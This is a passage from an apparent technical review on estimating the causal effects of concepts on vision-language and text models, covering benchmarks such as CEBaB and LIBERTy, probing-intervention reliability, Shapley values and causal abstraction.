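If researchers generate the data, they can change a concept and compute the effect, as Goyal and colleagues did with coloured bars and pasted objects. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) introduced Elements, a dataset of drawn shapes with adjustable properties such as colour, size, texture and position. Researchers control both the images that train a classifier and the examples that define a concept, so they can test, for instance, whether a vector for "stripes" also depends on where the stripes are in the picture.

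In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) used a simulator that draws toy brain images from a known causal graph. Of 100 labelled concepts, only 15 influenced what the trained networks computed. When the researchers raised the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts from 0 to 0.6, the importance of the irrelevant concepts, measured with linear probes, grew by a factor of 8 to 12. Measured with ICON, the researchers' own method, it grew by a factor of at most 1.2. ICON divides the variation in a layer's activations among all the concepts at once, instead of testing each concept alone.

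ICON's error at the layer before the output was 0.22, versus 0.39 for the best alternative (0 is a perfect match and 1 is complete disagreement). At the output, a standard regression measure did about as well as ICON (0.14 versus 0.15). The test used small image classifiers, and the true answer was each concept's share of the variation in a layer, which is different from its effect on the output.

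Researchers can also train a model to depend on a chosen concept, as Li and colleagues did with their 130 object recognisers. Rane and colleagues trained ten skin-cancer classifiers after pasting a microscope-lens artefact into between 0% and 90% of the melanoma pictures. Across these classifiers, ICON's score for the artefact at the output rose from about 0% to 43%. Rane and colleagues also tested the classifier trained without the artefact, using sets of pictures in which the artefact and melanoma were increasingly correlated. The linear probe assigned the artefact up to 12% of the importance in the last two layers, while ICON assigned it less than 1%.

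This classifier can't have learned to associate the artefact with melanoma, but the artefact could still change its output, for example by covering part of a lesion. Training may also produce a weaker dependence on an artefact than the researchers intended. Measuring the effect in each trained model is therefore safer than inferring it from the training data.

Finally, people can write the counterfactuals, as in Abraham and colleagues' CEBaB (2022), the benchmark of restaurant reviews. These texts are closer to real inputs than toy images are, but a writer can only guess what the customer would have written if the food had been bad.

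### Getting the order right

CEBaB contains only text. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) reports that CEBaB revealed that many popular explanation methods estimate effects poorly. These methods often did no better than simple matching, which looks for another review that differs in the concept of interest but has similar values for the other concepts.

Many methods don't try to estimate the size of an effect and only score how important each concept is. For such methods, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, proposed a weaker requirement called order-faithfulness. If S is a method's average score for a concept change, then for any two changes C₁ and C₂

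S(C₁) > S(C₂) if and only if CaCE(C₁) > CaCE(C₂)

Suppose two methods score three concepts for the restaurant question:

| | True effect | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| White tablecloth | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Wine glass | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Chalkboard menu | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Average error | | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Method A ranks the concepts in the correct order, but its effect sizes are all far off. Method B's effect sizes are almost exact, but it reverses the order of the tablecloth and the glass, whose true effects differ by only 0.02. Method A is therefore slightly better for choosing which concept to investigate first, but deciding whether the menu's influence is large enough to matter requires Method B, because Method A overestimates that influence more than tenfold.

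Gat and colleagues also prove that a method can rank the effects of concept changes incorrectly if it uses only observed data and ignores the causal structure. For every data-generating process, there is a slightly modified process, a model and a pair of concept changes for which such a method gets the order wrong. The proof adds a hidden confounder that reverses the order of the two true effects without changing the observed data. Because the data are the same in both cases, the method gives the same ranking, which must be wrong in one of them.

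The earlier restaurant figures show how this can happen. The apparent effect of 0.10 for a glass could come from a model that responds to glasses or from one that responds only to unlabelled tablecloths. If a menu has a true effect of 0.05 in both models, a method that relies on the averages will rank the glass above the menu each time, which is right for the first model and wrong for the second. The theorem shows that such errors are always possible, but not how often they occur.

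The other half of the theorem is that methods based on approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful. The proof requires the average output for the approximate counterfactuals to equal the average output under the true intervention. An image editor that removes the cutlery along with the glass doesn't meet this condition.

### LIBERTy's structural counterfactuals

LIBERTy, which is also text only, replaces CEBaB's human writers with a process that the researchers defined. For each dataset, they draw a causal graph of at least eight concepts and write an equation for each concept that computes its value from its causes and a random number. GPT-4o then writes a text based on the concept values, a persona (a few facts about the author), and a template taken from the structure of real texts. The persona and template make the texts more varied. GPT-4o always chooses the most probable next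 token, so the same instructions are meant to produce the same text.

To produce a structural counterfactual, Toker and colleagues keep the random numbers, persona and template fixed, change one concept, and recompute everything that depends on it. In the graph for job applications, for example, gender affects the applicant's rating only through other concepts, such as education and work experience. Changing the gender can therefore also change the education, and GPT-4o writes a new statement from the updated values.

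| Dataset | Texts | What the model predicts | Counterfactual pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interviews with nurses | Likelihood of experiencing violence | 1,317 |
| Disease detection | Posts on a medical forum | Disease | 932 |
| CV screening | Personal statements | Quality of the applicant | 998 |

These counterfactuals are exact for the invented process, but that process isn't meant to describe the real world. A small change in the instructions may also lead GPT-4o to reword text unrelated to the concept. The measured effect then includes the model's response to the new wording.

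Toker and colleagues score each method in two ways. Error distance is the average of three kinds of distance between the method's estimate and the measured effect for each text, and is 0 for a perfect estimate. Order-faithfulness measures how often the method correctly identifies which of two concept changes to the same text has the larger effect, for each class the model can predict. A perfect method scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.5. The table shows averages over three fine-tuned models and two language models used without fine-tuning, Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o.

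| Method | How it estimates the effect | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT Match | Finds a similar text, using an encoder trained on the same prediction task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| ConVecs | Finds a text with similar predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Approx | Finds a text with the same predicted concepts | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| ST Match | Finds a similar text, using general sentence embeddings | 0.49 | 0.65 |
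| PT Match | Finds a similar text, using an encoder without task training | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Counterfactual generation | Has a language model rewrite the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE | Erases the concept from the model's representation | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The figures for LEACE cover only the disease dataset and the open models. An eighth method, ConceptShap, scores concepts across a whole dataset, so it gives no scores for individual texts.

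FT Match did best overall, but its advantage depends on the model being explained. For DeBERTa, an encoder fine-tuned on the same task, its error was 0.16 and that of ConVecs was 0.34. For GPT-4o, the errors were 0.48 and 0.52. FT Match also uses an encoder fine-tuned on that task, so it may work well for DeBERTa partly because the two encoders represent texts in similar ways.

On LIBERTy, counterfactual generation ranked the effects no better than chance, although it had beaten matching on CEBaB. People made CEBaB's counterfactuals by editing short reviews, and Toker and colleagues suggest that a language model can imitate such edits closely. A LIBERTy counterfactual must be a text that the benchmark's defined process would have produced, and matching retrieves texts from that same process. The best method therefore depends on how a benchmark defines a counterfactual. The result also shows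 that the guarantee for approximate counterfactuals doesn't cover every rewriting method used in practice.

A method can also miss a concept that matters for an audit. When GPT-4o rated job applicants, the three concepts with the largest effects were work experience, education and race. FT Match listed age instead of race, and counterfactual generation listed socioeconomic status.

The same data show how strongly each model responds to a concept. Toker and colleagues report that language models without fine-tuning respond less to demographic concepts, and suggest that safety training is the reason. But on workplace violence, GPT-4o's sensitivity to race was 0.72, the highest of the five models and above the effect of 0.48 built into the data. GPT-4o also wasn't trained on these data, so a weaker response to age or gender may only mean that it never learned the invented relationships.

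### Comparable tests for vision-language models

Janizek and colleagues ran a similar test on a generative VLM, comparing their word ranking with known effects in simple drawings. They found a correlation of 0.53, so a linear fit on the scores would account for about 28% of the variation in the effects. The 800 comparisons are also not independent. They come from 16 features, five levels of correlation between feature and label, and ten resampled training sets. The features form opposing pairs such as red and green, and changing a shape from red to green has exactly the opposite effect to changing it back.

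When the test images had the same correlations as the training images, a method based only on correlation also worked well. The two methods performed differently only when Janizek and colleagues reversed one feature's correlation with the label in the test images. A method that treats correlation as causation could therefore score well on a benchmark without such a shift.

This experiment uses drawings and compares only two methods, a new one and a simple alternative, whereas LIBERTy compares eight. Two datasets of edited photographs, Counter-SNLI-VE and Counter-A-OKVQA, could supply more realistic reference effects. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* introduced them to check whether VLMs' explanations mention the objects that influence their answers. Each pair contains a photograph and a copy from which an image editor has removed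 one small object. Software rejected edits that changed more than 20% of the pixels or mostly changed the wrong region, leaving 2,466 of 6,000 candidates in Counter-SNLI-VE and 2,841 of 8,000 in Counter-A-OKVQA.

Three people then checked 60 pairs. The intended object was gone in 93.3% of their judgements, and the question still made sense in 86.1%. If the object remained in the other 6.7% of pairs, an average effect of 0.10 would be measured as about 0.093. The pairs could therefore serve as an approximate reference, as CEBaB's pairs do for text, although they cover only small objects that the software could remove cleanly.

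The study also shows how a score's design can hide failures. One of its scores counts a failure only if removing an object changes the model's answer and the explanation doesn't mention that object. If removing the object changes 5% of the answers, the score is 0.95 even when no explanation mentions the object. The researchers therefore also correlate whether an explanation mentions the object with how much removing it changes the answer probabilities. Across eight VLMs, that correlation was stronger for explanations written after the answer than for reasoning written before it.

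*CausalVLBench* (2025) tests whether VLMs can work out causal relationships shown in pictures. This is a different question from which concepts cause a model's own outputs, since a model could do well or badly on the benchmark whatever those concepts are.

A closer visual equivalent of LIBERTy would need scenes generated from a known causal graph, with the same random choices used for both pictures in a pair. A 3D renderer could do this. For example, it could remove rain from a street scene and close some of the umbrellas as a result, while keeping the buildings, people and camera the same. Researchers could then run any VLM on both pictures, measure how its output changes, and compare many methods' estimates with the measured effects.

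### Completeness and selectivity

When researchers change a concept inside a model, they also need to check that the intervention worked as intended. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measures completeness, which is how fully the target concept changed, and selectivity, which is how little other concepts changed. It uses separately trained classifiers, called validation probes, to read each concept from the activations before and after the intervention.

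Let δ be the total variation distance between two probability distributions, which is half the sum of their absolute differences. For an intervention that gives a concept a new value,

completeness = 1 − δ(probe's output after the intervention, intended output)

selectivity = 1 − δ(probe's output for another concept before, after) / m

where m is the largest possible change. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so an intervention needs both to score well. Doing nothing would be perfectly selective but would leave the target concept as it was.

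Suppose a researcher changes a photograph's activations from "glass" to "no glass". The glass probe should then give a probability of 0 but gives 0.2, so completeness is 0.80. The tablecloth probe's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6. The largest possible fall is 0.9, so selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.9 = 0.67. Reliability is about 0.73. If P(yes) changes, the weaker tablecloth signal may be part of the reason.

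Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT, a text model. The target concept was whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, which determines the verb form. In "the boy with the keys … the door", the model should choose "locks" because "boy" is singular, even though "keys" is plural. The other concept was whether the noun just before the verb is singular or plural when that noun isn't the subject, as with "keys". The table gives results for the last layer, with each method set to the strength at which it was most reliable.

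| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Sets a new value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Sets a new value, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Sets a new value, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Sets a new value, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Removes the concept, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes the concept, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

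No method was reliable at every layer. The nonlinear methods did best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did best in layers 10 to 12. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP, so its higher completeness must come from setting a new value instead of removing the concept. Canby and colleagues point out that the subject of an English sentence is always singular or plural. A removal method can therefore produce activations that no sentence would produce, and the validation probes may be inaccurate on them. Trying to remove "colour" from a photograph of a car would cause the same problem, but removing "wine glass" would not, because many ordinary photographs contain no wine glass.

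More complete interventions generally had a larger effect on BERT's choice of verb. At most intervention strengths, AlterRep reduced accuracy from 98.6% to almost zero. This test used only the last layer, so it can't show how BERT uses grammatical number in earlier layers. Selectivity also covers only the concepts someone chose to measure. An intervention on the concept of a glass could pass a check for effects on tablecloths and still change the model's representation of dim light.

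Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, apply the same measures to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M, again with text. Their method, HDMI, doesn't use a probe to find the direction of the change. It follows the gradient of

logit of the intended word − logit of the original word

and repeatedly moves the activation h in the direction that increases this difference. To change "is" to "are", for example, it makes "are" more likely and "is" less likely. Khorasani and colleagues report higher reliability than earlier methods.

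HDMI is useful for controlling a model, but it selects the direction for its effect on the answer, so a changed answer is weak evidence about what the model normally uses.

### Predicting behaviour on new data

A correct estimate of an effect should help predict how the model behaves on different data. In the earlier figures for places other than restaurants, P(yes) was 0.25 with a glass and 0.15 without one. If glasses appear in 20% of these photographs, the average P(yes) is 0.17. In a new collection where they appear in 80%, it should rise to 0.23. A clearly different result would mean the estimate is wrong or the collections differ in some other way that affects the model.

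In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ask a related question about a vision-language-action model, which receives camera images and an instruction and outputs robot arm movements. They blur random parts of the images and measure how much the predicted movement changes. They take the most influential regions, which together account for the top 10% of total influence, and calculate what share of them show things irrelevant to the task, such as a wall or a reflection. A high share suggests the model relies on the wrong parts of the image.

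The researchers tested one model, π0.5, on 41 simulated tasks, 23 of which it had not been trained on. They ran each task 25 times with each of five random seeds. The model usually succeeded less often on tasks where irrelevant regions had more influence, with a correlation of −0.77 between the share of irrelevant regions and the success rate. They highlight the 10% cut-off because it gave a stronger correlation than 1%, 5%, 15% or 20%.

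This correlation combines familiar and unfamiliar tasks, so differences between the two groups could produce it even if the share and success rate were unrelated within each group. Suppose every familiar task has a share of about 0.2 and a success rate of about 80%, while every unfamiliar task has a share of about 0.5 and a success rate of about 10%. The overall correlation would be strongly negative, but the share wouldn't help predict which unfamiliar tasks will fail. Reporting the correlation separately for the 23 unfamiliar tasks would test whether the relationship holds within that group. Zhang and colleagues also measured the share and success rate on the same tasks, so the study doesn't show that measurements on familiar tasks can predict success on new ones.

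Blurring a region changes every concept in it at once, so the experiment doesn't show which of a cup's colour, shape or position matters. A prediction about red cups in a new kitchen would require a separate estimate for each.

### Comparing image edits with internal interventions

Editing a concept in the input and changing it inside the model should give similar results if the internal change represents the concept well. Janizek and colleagues' drawings allow this comparison, because their scores come from internal gradients and the reference effects from changing the images. The scores and effects agreed reasonably well for six of the eight pairs of features, but not for the two that concern position.

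The failure for position may come from the CLIP-type model whose word scores the researchers used to build the concept vectors. If that model can't reliably distinguish left from right, the resulting vector won't represent position, even if OpenFlamingo does. Building the vectors from the known positions in the drawings instead would show whether the word scores were the problem.

LEACE estimates a symptom's effect on a text model by erasing the symptom from the model's representation. On individual texts, these estimates ranked the symptoms about as well as guessing would, judged against the effects of changing the symptom in the text. For DeBERTa, however, two of the three symptoms LEACE ranked as most important, dizziness and light sensitivity, were also among the three with the largest true effects. LEACE may do poorly on individual texts because it removes only what a linear classifier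 can detect. Linear methods may also fail to remove a concept fully enough to match its absence from the input, as the low completeness of INLP and RLACE in BERT suggests.

Agreement between the two kinds of intervention is more convincing when they don't share errors. If an editor removes a fork along with every wine glass, and a researcher computes the "wine glass" vector from the same edited photographs, both estimates will include the effect of the fork and may agree closely. This shared error is less likely if the researcher computes the vector from rendered scenes and compares its effect with that of edits to real photographs.

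## When a concept is not a well-defined cause

Some questions about a concept's effect have no single answer, even with an image editor that never makes mistakes. The concept may cover many different things, consist of other concepts, or matter only in combination with others. These problems come from the question itself, so more photographs don't solve them.

### Many versions of one concept

"Add a wine glass" describes many different edits. Suppose a full glass next to a plate raises P(yes) for the restaurant question by 0.16, while an empty one on a windowsill raises it by 0.01. The effect of adding a glass then depends on which glass the researcher adds and where.

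Medical statisticians have the same problem with treatments. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, give the example of surgery, whose outcome can depend on the surgeon. They write Y(a, k) for a patient's outcome under version k of treatment a, and K(a) for the version that the patient would receive if assigned treatment a. The overall effect of treatment a compared with treatment a\* is

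E[Y(a, K(a))] − E[Y(a\*, K(a\*))]

For the photographs, K is the particular glass that the editor draws. If 60% of the added glasses are full and next to plates, and 40% are empty and on windowsills, the overall effect is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.10. If another editor draws 20% of the first kind and 80% of the second, the effect is 0.04. Both estimates are correct, and randomly assigning photographs to the edit wouldn't remove the difference between them.

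Sometimes an average over versions is what someone needs. VanderWeele and Hernan point out that a patient often can't choose the surgeon, and that the best surgeon can't perform every operation. Similarly, anyone who wants to predict a VLM's answers on customers' photographs needs an average over the glasses customers own, which may differ from the glasses an image editor tends to draw. Versions don't matter if they all lead to the same outcome, but VanderWeele and Hernan note that this can depend on which outcome is measured. For example, the colour of the wine may have a large effect on the answer to "What are they drinking?" but none on the answer to "Is this a restaurant?"

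Epidemiologists have argued about whether researchers should always have to specify the exact intervention. Obesity is a disputed case because exercise and liposuction can both reduce a person's weight but may affect mortality differently. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that under such a rule obesity, high blood pressure and male gender would no longer count as causes, and epidemiologists could study only interventions. Defenders of the rule replied that an intervention has to be well defined but need not be humanly feasible. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016), in *Authors’ Reply to: VanderWeele et al., Chiolero, and Schooling et al*, answered that the defenders had not made clear what an intervention is or what makes one well defined.

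No description removes every difference between versions of a treatment. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of "starting breastfeeding", which covers different durations, exclusive or supplemented feeding, and feeding at the breast or from a bottle. The remaining differences matter if they change the outcome, which is easy to test for a VLM. A researcher can add ten different full wine glasses to the same photograph, one at a time, and compare the answers. If P(yes) ranges only from 0.59 to 0.61, "a full wine glass next to a plate" is specific enough for that photograph. If it ranges from 0.50 to 0.80, the researcher should make the description more detailed or report the range.

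Using a single version also makes the effect well defined, but narrower. Goyal and colleagues mention that one could paste the same image of a car into every picture. This would estimate the effect of that car, which could differ from the effect of cars in general.

### Concepts that consist of other concepts

No edit can change a smile without changing the mouth, because the position of the mouth is part of what a smile is. This relation is constitutive rather than causal. Rain causes wet hair, but each can occur without the other, since hair can stay dry under an umbrella or get wet in a shower. Body mass index has a constitutive relation to weight and height. It is weight divided by the square of height, so it cannot change while both stay fixed.

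Treating such concepts as separate causes leads to double counting. Suppose a researcher finds that adding a smile raises the probability that a VLM recommends a job candidate by 0.08, and that raising the corners of the mouth also raises it by 0.08. If the two edits produce the same pictures, their combined effect is 0.08, not 0.16. A regression can't divide this effect between them if the two labels always agree, because coefficients of 0.08 and 0 fit the data as well as 0.50 and −0.42. The direct effect of the smile "apart from the mouth" is undefined, because no picture shows a smile without raised corners of the mouth, or the reverse.

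Researchers can avoid this problem by describing the picture at one level of detail. For a face, they might vary the corners of the mouth, the visibility of the teeth and the narrowing of the eyes, each of which can change without the others. "Smile" then refers to certain combinations of these features, and its effect is an average over those combinations. The facial-movement experiments by Huynh and colleagues work at roughly this level of detail.

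Splitting a concept into parts makes the edits well defined, but the parts' separate effects may not add up to the effect of the whole concept. For example, a VLM might respond to raised corners of the mouth only when the eyes also narrow. For a concept such as danger or a painter's style, people may also disagree about what the parts are. A researcher who defines "cartoon style" as thick outlines and flat colours measures the effect of those two properties. Someone who thinks large eyes are essential to the style could reasonably object to calling that combination "cartoon style".

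### Concepts that cause or exclude one another

When one concept influences another, as rain influences umbrella use, researchers have to choose between the total and the direct effect. The total effect is more useful for predicting how a model's output differs between wet and dry days, as long as the edits reproduce what people do in the rain. The direct effect shows whether the model responds to the rain itself.

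Concepts that exclude each other have no single "absent" value. A photograph that no longer shows a kitchen has to show some other place. Suppose P(yes) for the restaurant question is 0.90 in a restaurant, 0.30 in a home kitchen, 0.10 in an office and 0.10 on a beach. A kitchen lowers P(yes) by 0.07 relative to the average of the other three settings (0.37), but raises it by 0.20 relative to only the office and the beach.

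For concepts with many values, Goyal and colleagues choose one value as the base and compare it with an average over all the others. This average weights each alternative equally, so adding or removing a rare value can reverse the sign of the result. (Their printed formula also divides by the total number of values, including the base, which would give a nonzero effect even if changing the value made no difference.) Reporting each comparison separately avoids the arbitrary weights and shows which alternative is responsible for a large effect.

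### Social categories as causes

Audits often report that gender or race affects a VLM's output. One objection to such claims is the statistician Paul Holland's 1986 slogan, "no causation without manipulation". On this view, a person's race or sex has no causal effect in the experimental sense, because no one could have assigned it differently. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) notes that Holland meant manipulation that is possible in practice, whereas the philosopher James Woodward requires only that it be possible in principle.

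An audit of a VLM avoids part of this objection because the model receives only a picture. A researcher can change the pixels even though nobody could reassign the person's sex, and the experiment estimates the effect of perceived signals, such as the shape of a face. The same reasoning supports studies that send employers identical job applications under different names. They change what the employer reads about the applicant, not the applicant's race.

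The philosopher Lily Hu and the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argue that a social category such as sex is partly made up of the roles, expectations and practices that researchers usually draw as its effects in causal diagrams. If so, a researcher can't change sex and hold all of these fixed, just as an editor can't change a smile and hold the mouth fixed. Goyal and colleagues' ideal test of a "doctor" classifier changes the person's sex and keeps the clothes fixed. But a man's suit can have a different social meaning on a woman, so the two pictures may differ in more than sex even if every pixel of the suit is identical. Changing the suit to a typical woman's suit doesn't solve the problem either, because it assumes that clothing is part of the category.

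In *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (2016), the political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow propose treating race as a collection of components, such as skin colour, dialect, name and neighbourhood. Some of these can change separately, and researchers can study the effect of each. Applied to the "doctor" test, this approach might give the following invented results for photographs that originally show men:

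| What changes to a typical woman's version | P("doctor") | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 | – |
| Face | 0.66 | −0.04 |
| Hair | 0.68 | −0.02 |
| Clothes | 0.62 | −0.08 |
| Face, hair and clothes | 0.50 | −0.20 |

The three separate changes add up to −0.14, so another −0.06 comes from combining them. Each number is the effect of a specific edit, and people can accept all of them without agreeing on what sex is. An audit that changes only faces, such as the one by Chen and colleagues, estimates the kind of effect in the second row. It could therefore find little bias in a model that responds strongly to clothing or hairstyle.

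Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's criticism still applies to the choice of components and to the conclusions drawn from them. What counts as "a typical woman's clothes" depends on a social norm. An auditor who calls the clothing effect (−0.08) sex discrimination, or dismisses it as a legitimate response to how people dress, needs an argument about fairness that the experiment can't supply. The component approach works well for finding out what the VLM responds to, but it does not show that a face edit captures the effect of sex or race as a whole.

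### Redundant and joint causes

In the earlier example of sufficient sets, a tablecloth and a menu were either each enough for a "yes" or both needed. In this truth table for the two cases, 1 means that the concept is present or that the model answers "yes":

| Tablecloth | Menu | Answer if either is enough | Answer if both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
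| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Shapley values, which come from the theory of how to share the gains of cooperation, divide the combined effect among the concepts. One adds the concepts in every possible order and averages the change that each concept makes when its turn comes. If v(S) is the output when only the concepts in the set S are present, concept i out of n receives

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

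where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i. The common measures give these results for a photograph with both a tablecloth and a menu:

| Measure | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the tablecloth only | 0 | 1 |
| Remove the menu only | 0 | 1 |
| Remove both | 1 | 1 |
| Start with neither and add the tablecloth | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.5 | 0.5 |

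In the first case, a researcher who removes one concept at a time would conclude that neither concept matters. Using Shapley values avoids this mistake, and the values add up to the full effect of 1, but they are the same in both cases, so they don't show whether covering the menu would change the answer. Single removals distinguish the two cases, but they can't distinguish redundant concepts from irrelevant ones, because removing one concept of either kind changes nothing. Removing several concepts together, as Canizales and colleagues do, reveals the difference.

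Shapley values also depend on which concepts the researcher lists. If a waiter's apron is a third cue that would be enough by itself to produce the output, and all three cues are present, each receives one third. The tablecloth's share therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.33, even though the model and the photograph are the same. If the researcher leaves the apron off the list and it stays in every edited picture, the tablecloth and the menu both receive zero.

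A concept's average effect over a collection also depends on how often the other concept appears. Suppose 80% of the photographs contain a menu. If either concept is enough, setting the tablecloth to present instead of absent changes the answer only in the 20% without a menu, so the tablecloth's CaCE is 0.20. If both are needed, it changes the answer only in the 80% with a menu, so the CaCE is 0.80. In a collection without menus, the two values would be 1 and 0.

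Some theories of causation handle redundancy by allowing other conditions to change. Under Halpern and Pearl's account of "actual causality", the tablecloth can count as a cause because it makes a difference once the menu is absent. This matches the ordinary judgement that a tablecloth can help explain a "yes" even if the menu would have been enough. However, the account can only be used to decide whether the tablecloth was a cause in a single photograph, not to measure how large its effect was.

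Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since ten concepts would require 1,024 versions of each photograph. Researchers can instead sample combinations at random, or test all single removals and pairs. Testing singles and pairs finds two cues that are redundant with each other but would miss a set of three. Removing all the suspected cues together is a useful first test, since a large joint effect with small single effects indicates redundancy.

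### Concepts missing from the list

A VLM may respond to features missing from the list of candidate concepts, such as faint differences in texture that people don't notice or a pattern that people can see but have no word for. Such omissions don't invalidate a well-made edit. If removing a glass from an image changes the answer and nothing else in the image has changed, then the glass affects the answer, whether or not dim light does too.

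The omission matters more for explaining the effect. Suppose a model responds to thin vertical highlights, which appear on wine glasses and polished candlesticks. Removing a glass from a photograph changes the answer, so "wine glass" has a real causal effect in that photograph. But a user who concludes that the model relies on glasses would wrongly expect the same effect from a frosted glass and none from a polished candlestick. The highlight is the more accurate concept, but it was not on the original list.

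Claims that a list is complete are the most vulnerable. Finding that ten concepts affect an answer doesn't show that they are the only ones. One test is to compare photographs that have the same values for all ten. If P(yes) is 0.95 for one and 0.60 for another, then the model is responding to something else, such as an unlisted concept or a different version of a listed one. The share of the variation in the output that remains among such photographs is

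E[Var(Y | C₁, …, C₁₀)] / Var(Y)

A value of 0.40 means that the ten concepts, in all their combinations, leave 40% of the variation unexplained. The value can be low even when the list is missing a concept, because a concept that is present exactly when a listed one is adds no unexplained variation. For example, leaving tablecloths off the list would not raise the value if they appeared in every photograph with a wine glass and in no others.

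People can also learn to recognise a concept after an experiment draws attention to it. The skin-lesion study by Janizek and colleagues began with the words "tattoo" and "purpura", and the images showed that the relevant property was probably surgical ink. So a fixed vocabulary limits a particular experiment more than it limits human understanding. But small changes to many pixels that people can't see can change a network's output, and it's unlikely that every such pattern has a useful name.

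### Naming a variable inside the model

Researchers who find an influential direction in a VLM's activations may want to call it the model's "wine glass" variable. The theory of causal abstraction makes this claim precise. A simple algorithm with named variables describes a network if one can match its variables to parts of the network so that intervening on a variable has the same effect as intervening on its matched part.

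Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task that uses two pairs of objects. The correct answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm computes whether the first pair matches (B₁) and whether the second pair matches (B₂), then checks whether B₁ and B₂ are equal. In a small network they built by hand, two units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁) for the first pair. Both are zero if the objects match, and exactly one is positive if they don't, so the two units together correspond to B₁.

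To test this correspondence, one runs the network on a base input in which both pairs match, but replaces the values of those two units with their values from a source input whose first pair doesn't match. Making the same swap for B₁ changes the algorithm's answer from "yes" to "no", so the network's answer should change too. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

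In trained networks, a variable is usually spread over many units. Researchers therefore use an invertible function φ, called an alignment map, to convert the activations into new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates between two inputs and convert the result back. Distributed alignment search trains φ so that the network's outputs after the swap match the algorithm's. Most studies use a rotation or another linear map for φ, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be linear.

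Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a restriction on φ, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, which is true of digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
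- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network and the algorithm give the same answers to ordinary inputs.

For example, suppose a VLM answers "yes" exactly when a photograph shows a tablecloth. One algorithm detects the tablecloth and reports it. A second algorithm first computes whether exactly one of the two concepts "tablecloth" and "glass" is present, then reverses the result if there is a glass. Both algorithms always give the same answers. If the VLM meets the assumptions, there is a map under which it implements the second algorithm, including the strange intermediate variable. This is possible because each input produces distinct activations, which a sufficiently flexible function can use like a lookup table to produce whatever activation gives the required answer.

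The experiments by Sutter and colleagues go beyond the theorem by including networks that can't do the task. Language models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm has a variable for the order of the names. With flexible maps, the interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% in untrained models. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. In a small network for the task with two pairs, flexible maps reached more than 80% before any training. The study tested no VLMs, but the assumptions aren't specific to text.

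The flexible maps did fail one important test, because their accuracy was low when the test sentences used different names from those used to train the map. Geiger and colleagues base their reply on this kind of generalisation. They accept that a network implements an algorithm even if the map is complicated, because the map does let someone control the network. But they deny that every such implementation explains the network's behaviour. A good explanation should also predict what happens with new inputs, and that is more likely if the map follows how the network processes information. For a "wine glass" variable, this means testing the map on new kinds of glass and new settings, not just on new photographs of the same tables.

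A different reply is to allow only linear maps. The general theorem then no longer applies, but some networks may represent concepts nonlinearly, and linear maps can also produce false matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens when one direction in the activations separates inputs with a concept from inputs without it, and another direction changes the output. A linear map can connect the two directions even if the network never does.

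Suppose a model's activations consist of two numbers. The first is 2 for photographs with a wine glass and −2 for those without, but later layers ignore it. The second is −0.5 for both, and the model answers "yes" only when it is above zero, so the answer is "no" with or without a glass. An experimenter then takes the activations for the photograph without a glass, (−2, −0.5), and replaces their component along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 with the component from the photograph with a glass. This adds 2 to both numbers, giving (0, 1.5), and the answer changes to "yes". The diagonal therefore looks like a "wine glass" variable that causes "yes", although real glasses have no effect on the answer.

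Sutter and colleagues produced such a false variable in the language model Pythia-1b by training a map for a nonsensical rule in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Swapping the supposed variable then made the subject's gender influence the verb, as in "the woman next to the counter are". The map was a rotation followed by a linear transformation of just two coordinates.

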